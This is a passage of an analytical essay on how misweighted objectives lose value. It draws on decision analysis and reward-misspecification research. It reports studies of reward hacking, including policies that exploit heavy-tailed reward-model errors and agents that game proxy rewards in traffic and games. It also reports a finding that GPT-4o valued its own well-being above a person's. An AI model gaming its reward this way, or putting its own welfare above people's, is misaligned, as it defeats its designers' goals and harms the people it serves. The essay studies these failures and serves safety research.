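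Overweighting the bad is safer than underweighting it. In the table, an agent that overweights the bad by 5% chooses the second project, which halves the value but does no net harm. More generally, if an agent weights the good correctly, overweights the bad, and can always do nothing, it accepts a project only when the good is at least as large as the exaggerated bad, and therefore at least as large as the true bad. Such an agent can't do net harm, though it may miss almost all the available value.

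An agent that underweights the bad has no such limit if it can repeat a project. It scores each repetition of the third project as a gain of 10.25 points, when each one subtracts 5. Doubling the repetitions doubles the harm, and the agent has no reason to stop because its score keeps rising. Claims that tiny amounts of something very bad could cancel much of the value of a vast future rely on the same arithmetic.

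### A tiny weight on something worthless

An error in a weight can be tiny in absolute terms but unlimited relative to the true weight. Suppose the town has $100 million to spend, and true value is the square root of the amount it spends on clinics, in millions, so the most it can achieve is 10 points. The finance officer's objective also gives a millionth of a point for every brochure the town prints, although brochures are worthless. The guarantee requires an attribute with a true weight of zero to have an assumed weight of exactly zero, so even a millionth violates it.

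Whether the mistake matters depends on the price of a brochure.

| Price of a brochure | Spent on clinics ($ million) | True value (points) | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 10 | 0% |
| $10 | 25 | 5 | 50% |
| $2 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| $0.20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% |

At a price of $20 or more, the officer prints no brochures and the town loses nothing. Below $20, true value falls in proportion to the price. Diminishing returns on clinics make the problem worse, because each further million spent on clinics adds less to the officer's objective, while the ten-millionth brochure adds as much as the first. An agent that finds a cheaper way to print does more damage with the same weights.

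The general inequality limits the loss to the error in each weight multiplied by the change in that attribute. The loss can be large here because the number of brochures can grow without limit. If the officer's objective never gives more than 1 point in total for brochures, the town can't lose more than 1 of its 10 points, whatever the price. Designers who want to avoid this kind of failure therefore need to limit the credit for every attribute, including those they think hardly matter.

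Agents can earn worthless points in games. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites one that learned to collect a high score in a racing game without completing the course.

### Errors with heavy tails

A learned reward can accidentally give enormous scores to a few worthless outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict people's judgments, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original language model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They hope the reward model's errors will be small as long as the outputs stay similar to those it learned from.

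Kwa and colleagues model the learned reward as true value plus an error, and show that the penalty's effect depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed and true value isn't, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and almost no gain in true value.

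Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such an error once in every thousand answers, and ordinary answers otherwise, raises its average reward by at least 10, but its divergence from the original model is only about 0.02. A policy that produces errors above a million once in every 100,000 answers also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. The penalty for the same gain therefore shrinks as the errors become more extreme. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

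The same problem arises without any penalty if someone selects the outputs with the highest rewards. When the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, a very high reward is almost certainly due to an extreme error. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs therefore approaches the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection instead raises their average true value without limit.

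To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and the one ambiguous distribution was also consistent with a light tail. They then searched for inputs that scored unusually high on the larger model. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would diverge from the original by more than 13, but raise average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the catastrophic pattern, though the search covered only a small part of the possible text.

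Light-tailed error isn't enough for safety, because the theorem that guarantees good results also requires the error to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think this requirement probably fails in practice. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies widely for ordinary outputs and not at all for exceptional ones. Selecting for very high reward then mostly picks ordinary outputs that happen to have large positive errors. They also point out that the catastrophic policies are only one way to earn a high reward, so training may not find them.

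Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce another error. Profits from trading shares, for instance, are heavy-tailed, and an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Misweighting alone rarely causes the catastrophic case, and the same is true of the rare, enormous errors that Demski feared. If an agent overweights an attribute with a heavy-tailed score, the extreme outputs it seeks are still valuable as long as the attribute's true weight is positive. The brochures were different because their true weight was zero.

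### When a value is missing altogether

Leaving out a value usually loses more than underweighting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, where true value is the sum of scores for ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of only the first two scores drives diversity and well-being to zero and gets a total of 14.1, a loss of 29%. A system that includes all four but overweights the first two by 10% and underweights the others by 10% loses 0.5%. They also prove that the loss from omitting an attribute can be arbitrarily large if that attribute can fall far enough and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or very bad.

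A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the result depended heavily on the model's assumptions. If resources can't move between attributes as freely as the model assumes, the attributes left out of the objective may be preserved.

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second condition doesn't identify the cases where optimising an incomplete objective is harmful. His example has two features, happiness and beauty, and true value is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy 2^(happiness) + 2^(beauty) ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty.

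The condition holds in this example, but whether the agent makes things worse depends on where it starts. If it starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness. Neth also objects that the condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though an incomplete objective can clearly do harm in such a world.

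He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every truly best outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the incomplete objective then can't reach the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the incomplete objective then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

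In the example, Minimal Balance holds whether we start from 2 or 3 of each, but Actual Balance holds only from 3. Neth finds both conditions plausible for objectives that leave out things people care about. He concludes that maximising a fixed proxy often does harm in the long run, and that this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, whose metrics he regards as proxies. His main remedy is to stop optimising when true value starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. He admits that people may not be able to tell when true value is falling, especially if the harm is delayed.

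Neth's results apply to objectives that omit features, and he notes that an objective with the right features and wrong weights is a different kind of proxy. In his example, an agent that gives happiness a weight of 0.55 and beauty 0.45, when both should have 0.5, ends with about 3.46 of happiness and 3.17 of beauty. It loses only 0.2% of the attainable value, compared with 36% for the agent that ignores beauty. But an agent that gives beauty a weight of 0.05 or less still produces none, just as if its objective left beauty out.

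Neth also compares the value lost by using a proxy with the value given up to find and maximise true value. Replacing the proxy is worthwhile only if the amount given up is no greater than the loss. In the example, a designer whose agent ignores beauty should be willing to give up as much as 2.40 points to have it pursue true value instead. If the agent already weights happiness and beauty at 0.55 and 0.45, perfect weights would add less than 0.015 points.

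## How wrong weights are in practice, and what the errors cost

Researchers usually can't measure the error in a stated weight directly, because they can't observe a person's true weights. Instead, they look for contradictions between the same person's answers. If two answers imply different weights, at least one answer is wrong, and the gap between the weights gives a rough idea of how large the errors are.

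### Weights that ignore the range

People should give an attribute more weight when its range widens. To test whether they do, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant, and explicitly told them to take the ranges into account. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem. For some students, for example, the worst apartment now had 15 break-ins a year instead of 20. Of the 40 revised weights, only one was exactly right. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five stayed the same.

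The correct changes were mostly between 0.01 and 0.05, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some of them. A second experiment, with 69 students, made the change much larger. The students considered a car buyer who gave fuel economy twice the importance of the car's weight, for cars that got between 10 and 30 miles per gallon. An invention then doubled every car's mileage. This also doubled the range of mileage, so the ratio of the two importance weights should have gone from 2 to 4. In one group of 34 students, 24 thought the importance weights should stay the same, and five gave the right answer. Keeping the old values of 0.667 and 0.333 when the right ones are 0.8 and 0.2 makes the importance of fuel economy 17% too low and that of the car's weight 67% too high.

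In the first experiment, the best option under the students' revised weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

Later researchers measured the problem with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 when people adjust a weight fully and 0 when they don't adjust it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted too little under both methods they tested. Monat gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean. Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of their six experiments. The exception used artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. This suggests that people usually answer from a general sense of how much an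 attribute matters, and attend to the range only when they have no such sense.

### Better questions, and the errors that remain

How an analyst asks for weights makes a large difference to how sensitive they are to each attribute's range. Fischer's experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three methods. According to Monat, direct ratings of importance had a range-sensitivity index of 0.12, and swing weights had 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up for a stated gain on another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

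Even an index of 0.62 can lead to the wrong choice. In Monat's car example, a buyer with that index would lower the weight on price from 0.7 to only 0.507, when it should fall to 0.179. The cheapest car then narrowly beats the most expensive one, by 5.07 points to 4.94, although with the correct weights it would lose by 1.79 to 8.21. The example is extreme because price has the largest weight and its range shrinks to a fortieth of its former size. Monat accepts that a low index often doesn't change the conclusion of an analysis.

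The weights people give in answer to trade-off questions can depend on which attribute the analyst chooses to compare with all the others. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. When the comparisons used the attribute each person considered most important, the average weights were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135, from the most important attribute to the least. When they used the least important attribute, the same people's weights averaged 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. The likely cause is anchoring, in which people start from an attribute's worst level and don't move far enough away from it.

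On average, this disagreement would make little difference. An agent with logarithmic values would waste about 0.8% of its budget if it used the second set of weights when the first was right. Some individuals were much less consistent. For one person, the weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.655 between the two methods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. This gave an intermediate weight for the two more important attributes. They regard the result as less biased, but their experiment did not independently establish which weights are right. They also describe an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which the correct weights were known. In that experiment, swing weighting and a direct rating method both gave minor attributes too much weight and major ones too little.

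Weights also depend on how an analyst lists the objectives. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five studies in which the analyst divided one objective into several parts, and all five reported that this changed the weights. Dividing an objective typically raises its total weight. In another experiment, people gave more weight to emission levels than to the illness they cause, although emissions mattered only as a sign of illness.

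Most of these results come from students making hypothetical choices, so Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions. The structure of the list could substantially influence the weights in those decisions too, but they found no evidence that people tended to weight everything equally. They report that showing people the ranges reduces range insensitivity, as does training.

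### Trade-offs in language models' choices

A language model can answer many thousands of such questions, so researchers can estimate the trade-offs that its choices imply. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving $500,000 or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model had to say which outcome it preferred, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the one listed first. They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers, using the formula

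P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the outcomes into a probability. The wider the gap relative to the noise, the more reliably the model picks the outcome with the higher average utility. The largest models were fairly consistent. Fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

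To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of each good and fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, one life in Japan had about the same utility as ten in the United States, and the model's own well-being had more utility than that of a middle-class American.

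If all lives count equally, that exchange rate is wrong by a factor of ten, but the loss depends on the decision. An agent with this rate would rescue one Japanese person over nine Americans, losing 89% of the attainable value. Now suppose the agent divides a rescue budget between the two groups and adds up their utilities. If a is the same for both groups, the exchange rate comes entirely from the difference in b, which doesn't depend on how the agent divides the money, so it splits the budget equally and loses nothing. Mazeika and colleagues asked about one good at a time, so their exchange rates alone don't show how a model would divide resources.

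The logarithmic curve may be a more serious error than the exchange rate. Under it, saving two lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. An agent that acted on such a curve would be wrong about how value grows with the number of lives saved, whatever its weights.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) later found that the exchange rates also depend on the task. It tested five models on 50 outcomes in five settings. The models either answered a question directly or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life typically varied by a factor of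 1.89.

Some changes affected choices that matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

If only one exchange rate is right, a model whose rate varies this much must be wrong in at least some settings. Suppose two attributes should have equal weights, but an agent weights one 2.47 times as heavily as the other. With logarithmic values, it wastes about 9% of its budget. Without diminishing returns, it could do much worse, since the proportional guarantee is only 40% of the attainable value. For one in ten pairs of outcomes, the exchange rate varied by a factor of about 22 or more. These extreme figures are less informative than the median, because a ratio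 becomes unstable when one of the outcomes is worth almost nothing.

Critics also question whether the fitted utilities are weights in the ordinary sense. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that a model can rank outcomes consistently without attaching coherent dollar values to them, so it tests whether one set of dollar values fits a model's answers to different kinds of question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between such utilities and how models behave. An agent's measured weights may therefore differ from the ones that guide its actions.

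Comparisons with people are a more direct test of whether a model's judgments are right. *UtilityBench* (2026) compared how 25 people and a set of language models judged how bad the consequences would be in 1,500 cases. The two rankings correlated at 0.71, and agreement improved as the researchers combined more judgments. A correlation measures how similar two rankings are, but not how much value an agent would lose by acting on the wrong one. Decision analysts argued over this distinction in the 1970s.

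### The case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that simple weighting schemes predicted outcomes surprisingly well in settings such as graduate admissions and psychiatric diagnosis. Over the next two years, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, and then Howard Wainer, gave mathematical reasons for this. Wainer summed up, as McClelland quotes him, that "it don't make no nevermind" which weights an analyst uses. If so, an analyst could skip estimating weights and simply put every attribute on a common scale and add them up.

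With two attributes, the argument fits in one formula. Suppose the attributes have equal variances and a correlation of r across the options, and their true weights are w and 1 − w. The correlation between the true scores and the scores under equal weights is then

√[(1 + r) / (2 − 4(1 − r)w(1 − w))]

If two attributes are uncorrelated and their true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, scores based on equal weights have a correlation of 0.89 with scores based on the true weights. As long as the attributes aren't negatively correlated, this figure can't fall below 0.71, however lopsided the true weights are. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, compared equal weights with weights based on rank for up to ten uncorrelated attributes. The two sets of scores always shared at least 79% of their variance.

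Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, repeat Einhorn and Hogarth's argument that equal weights contain no estimation error, because nobody estimates them from data. Weights that fit one sample closely often do worse on the next, and Wainer showed that equal weights are more robust.

All of this depends on the attributes not conflicting. An applicant with good test scores usually has good grades too, so any sensible weights will rank most applicants in a similar order.

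### Why choosing differs from predicting

McClelland accepted these results for prediction but argued that they don't carry over to decisions. An admissions committee needs weights to judge a student with high test scores and low grades, or the reverse, but not to prefer a student who is better on both. Once the decision-maker removes every option that another option beats on all attributes, the remaining options that are better on one attribute tend to be worse on another.

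Stillwell and Edwards report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver that shows how much this matters. Seaver generated 1,000 options with five attributes and kept only the 100 that no other option dominated. The true weights were in the ratio 81 : 49 : 25 : 9 : 1.

| Assumed weights | Correlation with true scores, all 1,000 options | Correlation with true scores, 100 undominated options |
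|---|---|---|
| 9 : 7 : 5 : 3 : 1 (correct order) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1 : 9 : 25 : 49 : 81 (reversed) | 0.16 | −0.27 |

Even weak conflict between attributes can make equal weights very inaccurate. McClelland calculated that with eight attributes and an average correlation of only −0.11, scores under equal weights could share as little as 3% of their variance with scores under the true weights.

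McClelland's other objection was that correlation is the wrong measure. It depends on the scores of every option, which matters for prediction, but a decision-maker only needs to choose a good option. The value lost depends only on the best option and the one chosen.

Scores under the wrong weights can correlate weakly with the true scores and still lead to a good choice, or correlate strongly and lead to a poor one. On a frontier shaped like a quarter circle, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, scores under equal weights explain only about 12% of the variance in the true scores, but choosing by them keeps 89% of the attainable value. Stillwell and Edwards generated eight cars with random scores on four attributes, and four of the cars were undominated. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores under equal weights had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones, but equal weights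 picked a car worth 65.1 points when the best was worth 78.7, a loss of 17.3%.

### Newman's cars

Newman found a real case in a project by the Automobile Club of Southern California. The club's experts had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes and set weights that totaled 88 points. Fuel economy could earn up to 20 points and a small turning circle up to three. The club considered price separately.

Under the club's weights, the best of the 24 cars was a Volvo, with 68 points. Under equal weights, the best was a BMW, which scored 59 under the club's weights. If the club's weights are the true ones, choosing the BMW loses 13% of the Volvo's score. The worst car scored 44 points, so the loss is 38% of the gap between the worst car and the best.

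On Newman's scale for equal weights, the BMW beat the Volvo by only 87 points to 86, so a slight change in the scores could have prevented the loss. But under the club's weights the Volvo was nine points ahead, and the near tie under equal weights did not make the loss from choosing the BMW any smaller.

Newman also tried rank weights, which gave the most important attribute a weight of 11, the next 10, and so on down to 1. The Volvo scored highest under these weights in the full list, so nothing was lost. Rank weights look less reliable when the cars are divided into three price classes. The figures in brackets are points under the club's weights.

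| Price class | Best under the club's weights | Chosen under equal weights | Chosen under rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | Datsun 610 (58) | Datsun 610 (58) | AMC Matador (53) |
| $5,000 to $6,000 | Volkswagen Dasher and Toyota Corona Mark II (61 each) | Toyota Corona Mark II (61) | Toyota Corona Mark II (61) |
| Over $6,000 | Volvo 164E (68) | BMW 530i (59) | Volvo 164E (68) |

Rank weights lose value only among the cheapest cars, where they lose 9% and equal weights lose nothing. Equal weights lose value in one other class. Results from a single car market aren't enough to show which method is better.

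### A choice with two thresholds

In the police ammunition choice that McClelland re-examined, the least deadly bullet is best if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, a compromise bullet is best between 0.33 and 0.54, and the most powerful bullet is best above 0.54.

If the true weight is 0.54 and the city assumes 0.55, it buys the most powerful bullet instead of the compromise and loses 1.2% of the attainable value. At the lower threshold, if the true weight is 0.34 and the city assumes 0.33, it loses only 0.4%. In both cases the city buys very different ammunition but gets almost the same value.

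Larger errors lose far more value. If the true weight is 0.4 and the city assumes 0.6, it again buys the most powerful bullet instead of the compromise. That bullet is worth 0.4 and the compromise 0.628, so the city keeps only 64% of the attainable value. The city makes the same wrong choice as when it assumed 0.55 instead of 0.54, but the loss is about 30 times as large.

Equal weights always select the compromise. The compromise is the right choice for true weights between 0.33 and 0.54, but it keeps as little as 28% of the value as the true weight on stopping power approaches 1. McClelland found that weights of 0.67 and 0.33 keep at least 88% of the value, as long as the larger weight goes to whichever value matters more.

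### Knowing only the order

If the order matters most, an analyst may only need to ask people to rank the attributes. Stillwell and Edwards examined several ways to turn a ranking of n attributes into weights. *Rank-sum* weights give the attribute ranked R a weight proportional to n − R + 1. With five attributes, the weights are 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. *Rank-reciprocal* weights are proportional to 1/R, which raises the top weight to 0.44.

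A third method, *rank-exponent* weighting, also requires the weight of the most important attribute. It makes each weight proportional to (n − R + 1)ᶻ, with z set to match that known weight. The weights are equal when z is 0 and become rank-sum weights when z is 1. In three applied cases, Stillwell and Edwards found that weights based on rank came much closer to the full set of weights than equal weights did, once they removed the dominated options.

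*Rank-order centroid* weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With two attributes, they are 0.75 and 0.25. The table shows how well they can work in the ammunition case if the true weight on stopping power is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It gives each method's hit rate, which is how often it picks the best bullet, and the total value lost as a share of the total attainable.

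| What the city assumes | Hit rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 21% | 25% |
| 0.75 and 0.25, in the right order | 79% | 1% |
| 0.75 and 0.25, in the wrong order | 0% | 67% |

If the city ranks the weights in the right order, it picks the wrong bullet about a fifth of the time, but it loses little because these mistakes happen when the true weights are close to equal. The largest possible loss is 12%. The pattern is similar on a quarter-circle frontier, where the average loss is 2.6% with centroid weights in the right order and 11.9% with equal weights.

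Rank weights don't avoid the problem of range, because the correct order also depends on it. In Monat's car example, the buyer considers price by far the most important attribute in general, but it should have the smallest of the four weights because the prices hardly differ. If the buyer ranks price first anyway, rank-sum weights give it 0.4 and the car that is best on everything else still wins, but centroid weights give it 0.52 and the cheapest car wins.

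## Experiments with misweighted rewards

A more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively, including any errors in it. The general inequality allows a larger loss when the outcome changes more, so an agent that can reach more extreme outcomes can lose more from the same error, though it can also achieve more. Where the proportional guarantee holds, an agent with weight errors of up to 10% that gains new options still keeps at least 82% of what it achieved before.

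That lower bound on the true reward no longer holds when the objective includes penalties. Suppose a driving agent's true reward is the time it saves minus the disruption it causes, and the agent underweights disruption by 10%. At first, the best it can do is save 20 points of time and cause 10 points of disruption, for a true reward of 10. With a larger model, the agent learns to weave through traffic, which saves 120 points of time and causes 121 points of disruption. The agent scores this at 11.1 and its old driving at 11, so it switches, and its true reward drops from 10 to −1.

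### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of what happens as agents with a wrong reward become more capable. They trained agents on nine wrong rewards in four simulated settings, then scored the agents by the true reward. They varied capability by changing the size of the agent's neural network, how long the agent trained, how finely it could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were.

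They sorted the errors into three kinds: misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. An ontological error replaces one measure with another, such as using average speed instead of journey time to measure congestion. A scope error is measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

| Setting | Error in the reward | Kind | Did true reward fall as agents became more capable? |
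|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises illness too little | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
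| Blood glucose | Counts the cost of treatment instead of the health risk | Ontological | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |

By this summary, one of the four misweighted rewards was harmful, compared with four of the five other rewards. The harmful one underpenalised lane changes, and with it, true reward dropped suddenly as the models grew. Pan and colleagues call such drops phase transitions and warn that they make unsafe behaviour hard to predict from smaller models.

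The other errors produced some easily recognisable failures. When the reward measured congestion by speed, larger models learned to hold cars on the slip road so that traffic on the main road could keep moving fast. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that, in the pandemic setting, an agent that ignores political cost keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected.

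### How much nine cases can show

One of the four misweighted rewards was judged harmful, compared with four of the five others. This difference is weak evidence, because if the five harmful verdicts had fallen at random among the nine rewards, there would have been a 17% chance that at most one fell on a misweighted reward.

Other parts of the paper also cast doubt on two of the harmless verdicts. According to the text, longer training lowered true reward in the misweighted Atari case. The summary marks only one traffic case harmless, the one that underpenalises acceleration, but a later table, from a test of methods for detecting misaligned agents, labels 7 of 10 policies in that case problematic. If both cases counted as harmful, the tally of harmful cases would be three of four for misweighting and four of five for everything else, which are similar proportions.

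These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. The summary records whether true reward fell as agents became more capable, and a policy can be bad at every level of capability without getting worse. So "harmless" and "harmful" here don't indicate how large the loss was.

The summary also describes the weight errors only in words, such as "underpenalize", which could mean a penalty 10% too low or one a hundred times too low. The verdicts therefore don't show what happens when weights are nearly right.

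Even small errors in these rewards could have done serious harm, because the proportional guarantee does not cover rewards that subtract penalties from benefits. A reward made up only of penalties has a similar guarantee. If every weight is within 10% of its correct value, an agent that minimises the total incurs at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the lowest possible penalty.

### Keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour

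Later researchers reused Pan and colleagues' traffic and pandemic settings to test ways of limiting the damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the wrong reward correlates with the true one in the situations an existing base policy encounters. Under that assumption, how much a newly trained agent can lose relative to the base policy depends on the strength of the correlation and on how far the agent's behavior strays from that policy's.

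Suppose two attributes should count equally, but the reward gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally under the base policy, the assumed and true rewards have a correlation of 0.995. Suppose also that the new agent spends all its time in situations that took up 1% of the base policy's time. The theorem then guarantees that the true reward improves if the assumed reward rises by more than about 0.99 standard deviations. If rewards across situations follow a bell curve and the agent picks the top 1%, the assumed reward rises by 2.67 standard deviations and the true reward by at least 1.68.

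If the agent instead picks the top one in 10,000, the assumed reward rises by 3.96 standard deviations, but the theorem now requires 9.95. The guarantee therefore no longer applies under stronger optimisation, even though the weights are no worse. The true reward would probably still rise, because the theorem covers every possible reward with that correlation, including ones that are terrible in rare situations, and a weight error of 10% can't produce most of those.

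In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This rules out many of the stranger possible rewards and lets a designer see which features the worst-case reward relies on. In five settings, both this version and the one without the assumption had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises straying from the base policy.

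### Rewards for driving

Some published weights are wrong by far more than 10%. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited reward functions from 19 publications on training self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. Of the nine for which they could calculate the comparison, seven gave a higher score to a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

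To measure how much crash risk each reward permits, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 1, and a crash halfway scores −100. Driving then breaks even at 100 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 1,005 kilometres. Moving the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres would require a crash penalty about 100,000 times the value of a successful trip.

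The strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States do, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. Even if the teenagers' crash rate were acceptable, that reward would underweight a crash relative to a successful trip by a factor of at least 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world standards.

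Like Pan and colleagues' experiments, the audit doesn't isolate misweighting. In 13 of the 19 publications, the agent was also rewarded for behaviour that is only a sign of good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues point out that an agent can increase such a reward while making everything that matters worse, whereas trading one correctly weighted outcome for another can't lower overall value.

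All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) reports weights of 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01, chosen in the same way. Such weights depend on the agent that the designer tested. A high crash penalty can teach an agent that drives poorly to stay parked, so a designer may lower the penalty to get the car moving. The lower penalty then stays in the reward when the agent trains for longer or another team uses a better algorithm.

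Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They note that the penalty needed to discourage collisions generally rises with the agent's skill, so a weight that worked early in training can be far too low later.

### How far language models move when the weights change

Developers now often train language models on several rewards at once, and some have published the effects of changing the weights. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One set of weights gave accuracy 0.5 and brevity and clarity 0.25 each. Another gave accuracy 0.25 and the other two 0.375 each. They used three training algorithms in two experiments with different training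 settings.

| Experiment and algorithm | Accuracy with weight 0.5 | Accuracy with weight 0.25 | Length with each (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, GRPO | 83.2% | 83.7% | 701, 650 |
| First, REINFORCE | 78.9% | 77.8% | 837, 676 |
| First, RLOO | 82.7% | 83.0% | 677, 565 |
| Second, GRPO | 83.6% | 83.5% | 831, 842 |
| Second, REINFORCE | 76.4% | 75.5% | 1,375, 1,361 |
| Second, RLOO | 81.5% | 83.0% | 1,100, 824 |

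Halving the weight on accuracy changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and raised it in three of the six comparisons. Answers became shorter in five of the six, as expected from the higher weight on brevity. But the training settings had a larger effect than the weights. Under REINFORCE, the accuracy-focused weights produced answers of 837 tokens in one experiment and 1,375 in the other.

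Changing the weights has a clearer effect when the goals conflict. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained a smaller model to be helpful and harmless, and compared its responses to a request for sexually explicit material under different weights. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model firmly refused. With 0.5, it declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene instead. A single example can't show how much value depends on the weights, but in this one the lower weight led to a compromise rather than full compliance.

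### Curved, flat or cornered

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy and clarity hardly conflicted, and training for one tended to improve the other. For two of the models, clarity rose so close to its maximum that the plotted frontier between accuracy and clarity was a single point. A single point is the extreme case of McClelland's nearly square frontiers, on which even badly wrong weights lose little.

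The frontier can differ between models with the same goals. When Lu and colleagues trained Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy. Weights matter more for those models because the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

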